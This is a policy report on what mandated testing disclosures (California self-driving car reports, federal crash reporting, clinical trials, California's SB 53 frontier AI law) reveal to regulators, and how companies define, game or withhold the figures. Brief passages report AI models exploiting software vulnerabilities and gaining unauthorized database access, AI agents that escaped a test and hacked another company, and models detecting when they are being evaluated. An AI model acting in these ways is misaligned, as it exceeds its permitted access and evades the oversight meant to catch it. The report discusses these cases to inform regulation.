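# What Mandatory Pre-Deployment Testing Disclosures Have Revealed to Regulators

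## What testing-stage disclosure is and how it is supposed to work

A testing-stage disclosure is a legally required report on how a company's product performed in tests, which the company must make before the product's general release or as a condition of it. Companies that test self-driving cars in California file such reports, as do carmakers seeking emissions certificates and sponsors of clinical trials. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, now also imposes disclosure duties on developers of frontier models (highly capable general AI models, which the law defines by the computing power used in training). The hope in each field is that officials will learn about failures while they can still act on them.

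Officials need these reports because the company runs the tests. It chooses the roads or recruits the patients, keeps the logs, and is usually the first to work out why something failed. Before 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had few timely sources of information about crashes involving automated driving, and what it received varied by manufacturer, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a similar dependence in AI. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so California lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims.

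The party that knows most about a failure often has the most to lose by reporting it. "Far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results," Commissioner Marty Makary said in a press release from the FDA (2026), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. Current and former OpenAI employees made a similar complaint about AI companies in a 2024 open letter, which criticized the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the letter in its analysis of an earlier AI bill.

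### From an event to a decision

Several things must happen before a disclosure matters. An event must occur that meets the rule's definition of a reportable event, and someone must record it. The company must then report it in full and on time. Finally, an official must read the report, someone must check it, and the agency must make a decision.

Suppose a company called Alder is testing a self-driving car in California with a safety driver at the wheel. At dusk on December 3, on a street with a 25 mph limit, the software mistakes a cyclist for a parked object and the car doesn't slow down. The safety driver brakes hard and stops a meter short of the cyclist. Nobody is hurt.

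Whether Alder must report the near miss depends on how the rules define a reportable event. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the rule in force until 2026, a disengagement included any case where safe operation required the driver to switch off the autonomous mode and take over at once. The near miss seems to qualify, but if an Alder supervisor concludes that the car would have braked by itself a moment later, the takeover counts as a precaution and isn't reported. The rules that replaced disengagement reporting use more specific events, which creates a different kind of gap. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it proposed to count hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Alder's street has a lower limit, so the near miss would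 not count as hard braking however hard the driver braked, and Alder would have to report it only if it qualified as a system failure.

The former rule required companies to keep data on disengagements, but the quality of the record still depended on what the car stored and what the driver wrote down. A note such as "Cyclist, took over" would not show that the software had misclassified a person as an object.

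Alder then has to report. The rule called for a plain-language description of the facts, the type of road, and who or what initiated the disengagement. Annual reports covered the year to November 30 and were due on January 1. Alder's near miss happened on December 3, so it belongs to the next reporting year, and the company can lawfully wait almost thirteen months before telling the DMV.

If the car had hit the cyclist, different reporting deadlines would have applied. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* gave companies ten days to report a test-car collision that caused damage or injury. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) allows five days after the company has notice that its car struck a cyclist, and an unverified news story or lawsuit can count as notice. The order applies if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before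 the crash, so it still covers a crash in which the driver took over at the last second.

A DMV official has to read Alder's report and see why it matters. The near miss is one entry in reports covering more than 9 million test miles across all permit holders for the year to November 2025. It looks minor on its own, and someone would have to connect it with other entries to see a pattern, such as three more from Alder that also involve cyclists at dusk.

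Checking Alder's account requires other evidence, such as the sensor recording or a witness's account. California's 2026 rules add one independent source. Since July 1, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary. Because an officer issues the notice, the DMV can learn of the event even if the company would rather it did not. Other checks are narrower. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can flag apparent errors and inconsistencies in a trial's entry, and the sponsor must then address them. This can catch a table that does not add up, but not a side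 effect that nobody recorded.

In the last step, the DMV decides whether to act. It might keep Alder off certain streets until the company fixes its software. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new powers to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather in which its cars may operate. The DMV could also refuse a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can offer its cars for public use. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* bars deployment until the department approves an application. If the DMV does none of these things, the near miss will have changed nothing, even if Alder fully obeyed the rule.

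### Five ways the chain breaks

Some breaks come from the rule and others from the company's conduct. The examples below that name a law or an agency are real, and the rest continue the fictional story of Alder.

- The event is undefined. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and no injury or death follows, the theft alone is not a "critical safety incident" under SB 53.
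- The report is missing. The FDA found no results on the public registry for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the reporting rule.
- The report is late. Alder files its account of the near miss in March, two months after the deadline and a week after the DMV has granted it a deployment permit.
- The report is false. Alder writes that the driver took over because of glare, although its engineers know that the software misidentified the cyclist.
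- The report is gamed. Alder describes every takeover in the same stock phrase, "driver resumed control as a precaution due to a road user," which is accurate each time and hides the pattern.

These problems need different remedies. If the rule doesn't define an event, only changing the rule can fix that. An agency can spot a missing or late report if it knows one was due, which is easy for an annual filing but hard for a crash it has never heard about. To deal with false reports, it needs an independent record to check them against and a penalty for lying. Gaming is the most awkward case because a company that complies with the rule's wording may not have committed a violation.

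Penalties also depend on an agency's willingness to impose them. For trial reporting, the statute allows up to $10,000 for all violations in a proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues after notice, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes clinical trial reporting penalty guidance*. Yet McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, another law firm's summary, counts 232 preliminary warnings, eight formal notices and no fines since 2013. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table likewise lists eight recipients of formal notices and no penalties.

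### Who reports what, and who gets to see it

A law can require developers to report to a regulator without requiring them to publish, or the reverse. SB 53 requires both, but for different information. A developer must post a transparency report about a new frontier model on its website, but it sends reports of critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing them might endanger the public or interfere with officials' response to an incident.

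Publishing test disclosures lets people outside the agency examine them. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used California's disengagement reports to argue against removing human drivers. Confidentiality prevents this outside scrutiny, though it may also make companies more candid. NHTSA publishes most of each crash report but lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields, including the narrative, where a reader would look for an explanation of what went wrong.

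A routine report, unlike an incident report, covers the testing in a given period whether or not anything failed, so it can show how much testing produced a given number of failures. California's annual reports gave each car's autonomous miles by month. Clinical trial results must give the number of patients at risk alongside the number who suffered an adverse event. Incident reports arrive sooner but usually lack that context. NHTSA does not require companies to report miles driven or fleet size, and it warns that a company may have more crashes because it runs more cars over longer distances. A company may also report more crashes because its cars transmit crash data automatically, while a competitor may learn of similar crashes only if the owner calls. Incident reports are therefore more useful for identifying particular crashes to investigate than for ranking companies. The California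 DMV says its disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies either, even though they include miles driven.

| Regime | Who reports | What | To whom | When | Public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports (former rule) | Companies with testing permits | Disengagements and miles driven | California DMV | Every January 1 | Yes | Action against the permit |
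| Federal Standing General Order | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names | Crashes with an automated driving or Level 2 system engaged | NHTSA | Five days for severe crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of automated driving systems | Mostly | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series |
| Clinical trial reporting | The sponsor, or a lead investigator it designates | Design and planned outcome measures, then results | NIH, through ClinicalTrials.gov | Registration within 21 days of the first enrollment; results usually within a year of completion | Yes, sometimes after a delay | Up to $10,000 per proceeding, plus up to $10,000 a day after notice |
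| Vehicle emissions certification | Vehicle manufacturers | Emissions test results | US Environmental Protection Agency | Before sale | Partly | Refusal or loss of the certificate; fines |
| SB 53 transparency report | Frontier developers | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at release | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
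| SB 53 incident report | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

A Level 2 system, in the second row, is driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. SB 53 defines "large" developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Ziosi.

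Only two of these regimes are strictly pre-deployment. Emissions certification comes before sale, and California's disengagement reports covered cars under testing permits but not the same company's cars under a deployment permit. California's 2026 rules also cover cars in public use. The federal crash order is much broader, covering both prototypes and cars that customers have owned for years, so an investigation that begins with one of its reports does not necessarily show that pre-release disclosure worked.

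Clinical trials fall between the two. Sponsors register a trial near its start, but some trials study drugs that are already on the market. A sponsor seeking a product's first approval can delay publishing results until 30 days after that approval, but no later than two years after it certifies the delay. The FDA receives trial data in the application for approval, but doctors may prescribe the drug before the results appear in the public registry.

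SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" release, so the report need not precede deployment. The law also doesn't require an official to approve the release. The DMV can withhold a permit after reading an application, but California has no equivalent permit for AI developers. Even a frank report may therefore appear too late for anyone in the state government to act on it before the public has the model.

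### When a disclosure has informed oversight

In the rest of this report, a disclosure counts as having informed oversight if someone can trace an identifiable decision to it, such as a permit, an investigation, a recall, a rule or an approval. The near-miss report would meet this test if the DMV cited it in an order keeping Alder off certain streets. Consumer Watchdog's analysis would not meet it alone, because a campaign group's conclusion is not a DMV decision. On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared to owe trial results or had not completed the registry's quality review. Those messages would not meet the test either, because the FDA was following up on paperwork, not deciding anything about a drug.

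Rule changes are harder to classify. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains the new category of system failures partly by citing stakeholders who wanted to avoid overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations. This links the new rule to complaints about the reporting system, but linking it to a danger officials discovered in the reports would take more evidence.

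The test is strict and will miss some benefits. If Alder fixes its software to avoid reporting another near miss, the agency's files will not show that benefit. The test can also overstate a report's effect, since an agency may cite a company's filing in a decision it would have made anyway based on a news story. Where the dates are available, it is worth checking what the agency already knew when it received the report.

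## Three views of what mandatory disclosure achieves

Most people who argue about testing-stage disclosure hold one of three views. Some value it because it gives governments evidence they can't get any other way. Others, many of them at companies that had to file the reports, think that requiring companies to report a particular measure misleads readers and distorts the testing. A third group thinks companies' reports about themselves are useful only to the extent that independent checks and penalties back them up. These views overlap, and the California senator who wrote the state's frontier AI law has argued for two of them.

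### Evidence that governments cannot get elsewhere

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the evidence argument. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report in September 2024, after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. The argument has four premises. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what could go wrong. Governments need that knowledge early, because rules based on little evidence may be useless, while waiting for proof may leave no time to prevent the harm. Companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes, so sharing it adds little burden. And governments can revise their rules as the reports come in. The conclusion is that a state should require disclosure now, even if it doesn't yet know enough to set technical standards.

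Bommasani and colleagues use history to show how much companies can know that officials don't. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the link between smoking and harm while their own research confirmed it, and the evidence came out only through litigation. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues find AI developers secretive, though they do not accuse them of the same motives. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. The average score was 31% for steps to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models in use.

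They also explain how an agency could learn from reports about harm. It would start with a short list of tightly defined events, so that companies report the same things in the same way, then review the reports regularly and change the list when they revealed a danger nobody had anticipated. SB 53 requires a similar review of its own scope. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must report each year on whether the law's thresholds need updating (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

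By November 2026, some of the risks were no longer hypothetical. AI models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues restated the case that month, calling SB 53 a critical first step and saying California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Supporters of disclosure want it for different reasons. Consumer Watchdog, which wanted human drivers kept in self-driving cars, called California's disengagement reports "the only way the public can find out what's happening" in road tests. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and pre-deployment approvals. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as the information infrastructure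 for future policy. After a year with no serious incident reports, one supporter might conclude that the companies need no further rules, and another that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

The weakest premise is that governments will use what they receive. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that agencies need staff to read and investigate reports, and that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They add that reporting works best for risks that both companies and regulators want to find. Companies may not want to find a flaw that would delay a profitable product.

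The main texts behind this argument also share authors. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, as he disclosed in his 2025 article on SB 53, and the lead writer of the November 2026 paper. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and contributed to the 2026 paper, has since moved to Anthropic, a frontier model developer that files disclosure reports. Another contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them. These ties do not make the argument wrong.

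### A measure that misleads and distorts

The distortion argument grew out of California's disengagement reports. In *Defining Progress in 2020*, Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, asked whether 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads were comparable to 100 miles in busy Pittsburgh. Aurora's safety drivers took over whenever the car faced a situation its software could not yet handle, which for a time included every left turn across oncoming traffic. Those takeovers stopped once the software could make the turn, but testing in harder conditions could lead to new ones. A company's disengagement count can therefore rise because its testing has become more ambitious.

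Apple (2017) complained to the DMV that "subjective elements" in the rule led companies to report inconsistently, and that news coverage of the reports confused the public. It wanted companies to report only unexpected events or failures that required the driver to take control to prevent a crash or traffic violation, not a driver's "discretionary decisions" or software faults that did not affect safe operation. Apple also asked the DMV to drop a proposed requirement to describe what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, because this called for speculation.

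Apple's own definition requires the same speculation, because nobody can decide that a takeover prevented a crash without judging what the car would otherwise have done. Alder could classify its driver's braking as discretionary and leave out the near miss.

Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars and a former Waymo employee, argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) that the state was measuring the quality of prototypes when the public interest lay in the safety of the testing. He also thought the metric was pushing companies to do things that might be unsafe. Safe Autonomy's blog post *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020) explains how that could happen. Each time a safety driver takes over, it adds to the company's count of disengagements, so a driver who waits instead of acting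 at the first doubt may keep the count down. If journalists and investors judge the company by that count, its managers have a reason to tell drivers to wait longer. In the post's hypothetical example, a driver lets the car run a red light late at night because the junction is empty and taking over would add to the count.

The argument is that disengagement counts are not comparable between companies, or between years at the same company. Outsiders still rank companies by them, although the DMV tells them not to. Each company chooses the routes, instructs the drivers and decides which takeovers to report, so it can improve its count without improving its car. Some ways of doing this make the tests less informative, and others endanger people on the road. On this view, California should stop requiring companies to report the count.

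Most of the support for this argument is about incentives, with little direct evidence of what companies did. Safe Autonomy does not accuse anyone of deliberately testing unsafely. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, was more direct, writing that companies "carefully curate demo routes" and avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. But Vogt was describing demonstration rides, where a takeover looks bad whether or not the company has to report it. His account shows that companies cared about disengagements, not that the DMV's rule made their road tests more dangerous.

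The critics also disagree about the remedy. In *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (2021), Templeton described how Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover and disregarded the takeovers where nothing bad would have followed. He thought this was probably the right approach, because drivers would then not hesitate to take over for fear of a government report. Safe Autonomy had warned about this kind of filter. If a company counts only the takeovers that prevented a collision, it can leave out one where the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch.

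In a comment under his 2019 post, Templeton proposed instead that a crash should cost a self-driving company two or three times what it would cost a negligent human driver. That would reward safe testing without a disputed metric, but regulators would lose the early warning that a near miss can provide.

The companies had commercial reasons to care how people read the figures, and they promoted or dismissed them as it suited them. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved and said this showed "our cars are getting better" at handling a variety of situations. A year later it said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities, as Claims Journal reported. Cruise's Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. The following year, Cruise publicized its average of 28,520 miles per reportable disengagement,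 according to The Robot Report.

In *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (2020), Urmson reported 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles, or about one every 94 miles, and promoted the company's virtual testing as a better route to progress. Waymo and Cruise also objected, but they averaged more than 12,000 miles per disengagement that year, so poor results do not explain their objections. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid and others seemed "disingenuous." He thought companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement, though the rules already required it.

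The DMV has since accepted part of the criticism. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it said it dropped disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights." It still requires other reports, and the new rules also cover driverless cars that get stuck in traffic lanes.

### Reports worth only what the checks make them

The verification argument concerns the company's motives more than the choice of measure. Reporting a failure can hurt the company, and someone who has only the company's report can't see what it left out. If the company expects nobody to check, it has little reason besides conscience to be candid. Mandatory disclosure will therefore produce reliable information only if someone independent can test the company's account, and if the company would be worse off misleading officials than telling them the truth.

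In its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, supports extending the federal crash-reporting order for three years, but objects that companies can redact the narrative of a crash on a public road. It also criticizes the rule that manufacturers need not report a crash until they receive notice of it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate its BlueCruise driver assistance system, but had not designed those programs to transmit crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Consumer Reports proposes that any manufacturer with the technical ability to monitor its cars be required to identify and report their crashes. Otherwise, a company can avoid reporting crashes by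 not collecting the information.

Campaigners for clinical trial transparency can point to overdue trial results and the absence of FDA fines. That record shows that a legal duty and the threat of a penalty have not been enough to ensure timely reporting. It doesn't prove that fines would fix the problem, since nobody has seen how sponsors would respond to them.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes two objections to the AI law. The first is that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify that developers are keeping their commitments, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The second is that the law sets no minimum standard for those commitments, so a developer could publish a policy of doing essentially nothing about catastrophic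 risks and keep its commitments by following that policy.

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, and SB 53, which does not. He adopted the slogan "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* in July 2025 and said SB 53 "strikes the right balance." Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that by the late summer of 2026 he thought losing SB 1047 had been a mistake. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company, and state officials had said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argued that if SB 1047 had been in force, California could have started setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such incidents.

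OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, but the researchers agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly. Calvin said this left open what OpenAI knew and when. The best reason for making audits compulsory is that when investigators need a company's permission, the company can decide which questions go unanswered.

Audits would not have solved every problem in that case, however, because an auditor can't make an event reportable. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, but this is untested because the law never took effect.

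He also had a political stake. He was running for Congress at the time, and Mission Local reports that he had benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Consumer Reports has a smaller stake, since fuller public crash data would help organizations that evaluate cars.

### Where the arguments fit together

The evidence and verification arguments are easy to combine. Bommasani and colleagues write that "transparency alone is insufficient," a line ARI quotes in its case against SB 53, and recommend independent assessments and whistleblower protection. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required third-party audits for some AI systems, but legislators removed the provision before the final vote, as Singer and Phillips-Robins note. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether the law provides enough verification. Ziosi and colleagues say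 the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, while ARI says SB 53 gives them no systematic way to do so.

Someone can also reject one measure and still support disclosure in general, for example by considering disengagement counts useless but crash narratives valuable. Apple asked for a narrower definition of disengagement, and Safe Autonomy wanted California to encourage reports on the safety of road testing.

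The distortion and verification arguments are harder to combine. An auditor might confirm that Alder had counted every disengagement correctly, but the count would still be weak evidence of whether its cars were safe. Attaching heavier penalties to a poor measure could make matters worse, because companies would have more reason to game it. A regulator that accepts both arguments should therefore fix the measure before increasing penalties.

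The camps also disagree about confidentiality. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that safe harbors and other incentives can encourage companies to report, and they cite an aviation system in which NASA collects safety reports in confidence. Consumer Reports wants a strong presumption that the details of road crashes should be public.

### What evidence would count

The disagreements come down to five questions.

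- Do the numbers measure safety? If companies with fewer disengagements per mile later had fewer crashes on similar roads, that would support using the count. If the figure moved mainly when companies changed their routes or definitions, the critics would be right that it misleads. To show that the rule also made testing more dangerous, they would need something further, such as instructions telling safety drivers to hold off or logs of late takeovers.

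- Do companies report truthfully? The best test is to compare their accounts of serious failures with video, police records or other evidence they did not control. Close agreement would strengthen the case for relying on disclosure. If important facts came out only because an outsider had a separate record, that would support mandatory checks. Either way, known cases of deception can't show how often companies deceive, because successful deceptions stay hidden.

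- Do regulators act on what they read? A permit decision or recall that officials can trace to a report would favor disclosure. It would count against disclosure if they kept learning about problems elsewhere. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) finds that the DMV knew about cars stuck in traffic only from social media and the news. It also counts just two DMV actions against manufacturers. That count seems incomplete, since The Robot Report describes the suspension of another company, Kaizr, in 2021. But Kaizr had failed to file a disengagement report, so its suspension shows the DMV enforcing the paperwork, without telling us whether anyone learned from it.

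- Does committing in advance prevent selective reporting? Researchers can compare the outcomes that trial sponsors registered with those they later published. If the two usually match, and unfavorable results appear as planned, registration is working. Frequent outcome switching would show that a public commitment needs someone to enforce it. SB 53 relies on a looser commitment. Large developers must publish how they will test for catastrophic risks and then follow that plan, but they can change it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

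- Can regulators trust tests that the company runs? Independent testers can repeat the company's tests and also try the product in ordinary use. Similar results would support relying on company testing, while a product that performed well only under official test conditions would support independent testing. With AI, a gap need not mean that the developer cheated. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so an honest developer could report good results from a test that its model had recognized.

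## Does a count of disengagements measure safety?

California's former rule, section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, counted two kinds of event as disengagements. In the first, the autonomous mode switched off because of a detected "failure of the autonomous technology." In the second, "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately or, for a driverless car, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology. A count of these events could measure safety only if companies applied the definition in the same way and dangerous events usually led to disengagements, and there is good reason to doubt both.

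### How companies decided what to count

The rule did not define "failure." Driving software checks itself constantly, and most failed checks only produce a warning, or other code handles them, as Templeton explains in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* During testing, engineers may prefer the car to hand control back to the driver. One company could call that a detected failure and another a precaution. The second part of the definition was harder to apply, because companies had to judge what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

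The California DMV's description of the reporting rule did not match the rule's text. In its final statement of reasons, the DMV wrote that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions." The text did not cover a driver who switches to manual control at the end of a shift, because that driver has neither detected a failure nor responded to a danger. A company that followed the text and one that followed the DMV's description would have filed different numbers for identical driving. Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, warned that some companies reported events nearly identical to ones that others left out.

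Waymo replayed takeovers in simulation to judge whether they had been necessary. According to Templeton, a replay can show that the driver was nervous but there was no real problem, that the car would have blocked traffic or drifted out of an empty lane, or, at worst, that it would have collided with something.

Where the company draws the line on that list can affect its reported rate more than how well the car drives. Suppose Alder's cars travel 10,000 miles and its safety drivers take control 100 times. The replays show that the car would have carried on safely in 60 cases, done something clumsy but harmless in 20, done something dangerous with nobody nearby to hit in 15, and hit something in five. For the same equally safe car, Alder could report one disengagement per 100 miles by counting every takeover, one per 250 by leaving out the unnecessary ones, one per 500 by counting only dangerous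 behavior, or one per 2,000 by counting only collisions in the replays.

The replay also depends on guesses about how other people would have behaved. To simulate the near miss at dusk, Alder's engineers have to decide whether the cyclist would have kept a straight line, and a small change in that assumption could turn a harmless pass into a crash. Someone who sees only the final count can't check the assumption.

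### Apple's two counts

In 2017, Apple asked the DMV to limit reports to takeovers that prevented a crash or a traffic violation. The DMV never added that limit to the rule, but Apple began using a similar one in July 2018.

Jamie Waydo, who ran autonomous systems engineering at Apple, explained in a letter to the DMV, reported by AppleInsider, how the company had changed its reporting of disengagements. Through June 2018, Apple counted every manual takeover and every software disengagement. Its drivers took over for approaching emergency vehicles, construction zones, unexpected objects and anything else they thought required it, because the system could not yet handle all conditions. From July, Apple disclosed only "important disengagements," those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the rules of the road.

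Press coverage of Apple's disengagements became more favorable within a day. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019) reported 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1.1 miles. After the DMV released Apple's letter, MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* reported one important disengagement every 2,005 miles. The figures cover different periods and different kinds of event.

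| Period | Autonomous miles | Events reported | What Apple counted | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 14, 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | All manual takeovers and software disengagements | 0.32 |
| July to November 30, 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | Important disengagements only | 2,005 |
| DMV reporting year, December 2017 to November 2018 | About 79,700 | 69,510 | Everything until June, then important disengagements only | 1.1 |

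The well-known figure of 1.1 miles per disengagement therefore mixes the two definitions. About 70% of the miles behind it came from July or later, when Apple reported only 28 events. Excluding that period, the rate for the DMV's reporting year is about one disengagement per third of a mile. The usual comparison, 1.1 miles against 2,005, understates how much Apple's reported rate changed, which was by a factor of about 6,200 between the first two rows of the table.

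Nobody can say exactly how much of the change came from the new definition, because Apple did not publish counts under both definitions for any period. If Apple's cars had been just as good before July as afterward, they would have had about 12 important disengagements in those first 24,604 miles. Only about 12 of the 76,557 reported events would then have met the new threshold, and the definition would explain the whole change. If the cars instead became ten times better in July, the definition would still account for a factor of about 620. The cars would have to have become more than about 80 times better for their improvement to contribute more than the change in counting.

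Some of the improvement may be real. Apple's cars drove more than twice as far in the five months from July as in the previous fourteen and a half, which suggests that the testing program had changed. Apple may have been right to call its earlier count "over-inclusive," but its later count looks too narrow because the first part of the DMV's definition had no safety condition. A software failure that made the car hand back control was reportable even on an empty road.

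Software faults can also be dangerous. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down over tiny rounding discrepancies, according to the California State Assembly's background paper.

Apple reported one disengagement every 118 miles in 2019 and one every 145 miles in 2020 (Fortune, 2021). The 2019 figure was 17 times the rate of important disengagements in late 2018, even though Waydo had told the DMV that future reports would focus on important disengagements. The totals alone don't show whether Apple's cars got worse, whether they moved to harder roads, or whether Apple changed its reporting threshold again.

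Apple's increase from 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 to 145 in 2020 could be due to chance, because the company reported only 64 disengagements in the first year and 130 in the second. If disengagements occur independently, a difference at least this large would arise almost one time in five even if the car had not changed. Fortune nonetheless took the increase as a sign that the technology had improved.

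### Easy roads, few miles and crashes without disengagements

Small testing programs could also distort the statewide average. In the year to November 2017, twelve companies reported 2,304 disengagements over 507,126 miles, or one every 220 miles. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog told Bigelow that this was not nearly safe enough for deployment. But Bosch and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 1,440 of the disengagements, about 62%, while driving 0.5% of the miles. Without those two companies, the average was one every 584 miles.

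Bosch reported a high rate of disengagements, 598 over 1,454 miles. A spokesperson told Bigelow that Bosch was using its three cars in California mainly to test unusual and difficult scenarios, for systems it had no near-term plans to sell. That fits Urmson's point that more ambitious testing can raise the count. The DMV recorded the type of road for each disengagement, but only total mileage for each car. Officials could therefore see which disengagements happened on city streets, but not how many miles the company had driven there.

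The instructions given to safety drivers affect the count too. Apple told its drivers to take over early, which inflated its count. Drivers who delay taking over, as Safe Autonomy warned they might, would lower the count. A low rate could therefore mean that the car drives well or that its driver is slow to take over.

Cruise's record for the same year shows that a company could report far fewer disengagements and still have many crashes. In the first three months it reported 30 disengagements over 11,839 miles, or one every 395 miles. In the last three it reported 12 over 62,689 miles, or one every 5,224 miles. By this measure, its cars improved thirteenfold. Yet they were involved in 21 of the 27 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California that year, while driving 26% of the miles. In both September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements.

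That combination is possible because a crash can happen without a disengagement. If another driver rear-ends a self-driving car at a red light, the safety driver may have no reason or time to take over. The State Assembly's background paper cites a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, which found that 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Some of these may still reflect a fault in the automated car, such as braking suddenly for no good reason. A disengagement count would miss that fault if the automation stayed on.

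Crash counts are also an imperfect measure of safety. They include crashes that other drivers caused, and they don't account for traffic conditions. Cruise said more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles were in San Francisco, where traffic is difficult. Waymo had only four crashes that year, too few for a precise rate. Even so, the two measures gave very different results, with Waymo looking about four and a half times better than Cruise on disengagements and about 14 times better on crashes.

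### Driving that never entered the count

Even a consistent definition of a disengagement would have applied to only part of the companies' testing, because the California DMV excluded simulation, private roads and driving outside the state. Waymo says it drove nearly two million autonomous miles nationwide in 2017, but its California report for roughly the same period covered 352,545. A company could find and fix its worst problems on a private track before testing on public roads, which is good practice, but the DMV would not see those failures. A company could also move difficult road tests to another state.

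The DMV also excluded systems below Level 3, the lowest level at which an engaged system does the whole driving task. Tesla held a testing permit but reported no autonomous miles for the year to November 2018, as Consumer Watchdog noted. Its customers were using Autopilot, which Tesla classes as Level 2 driver assistance. If a Tesla owner grabbed the wheel to avoid a barrier, the state did not count it as a disengagement. Tesla's zero miles in the DMV's data therefore reflected how it classified its system and could not be used to judge how well the system drove.

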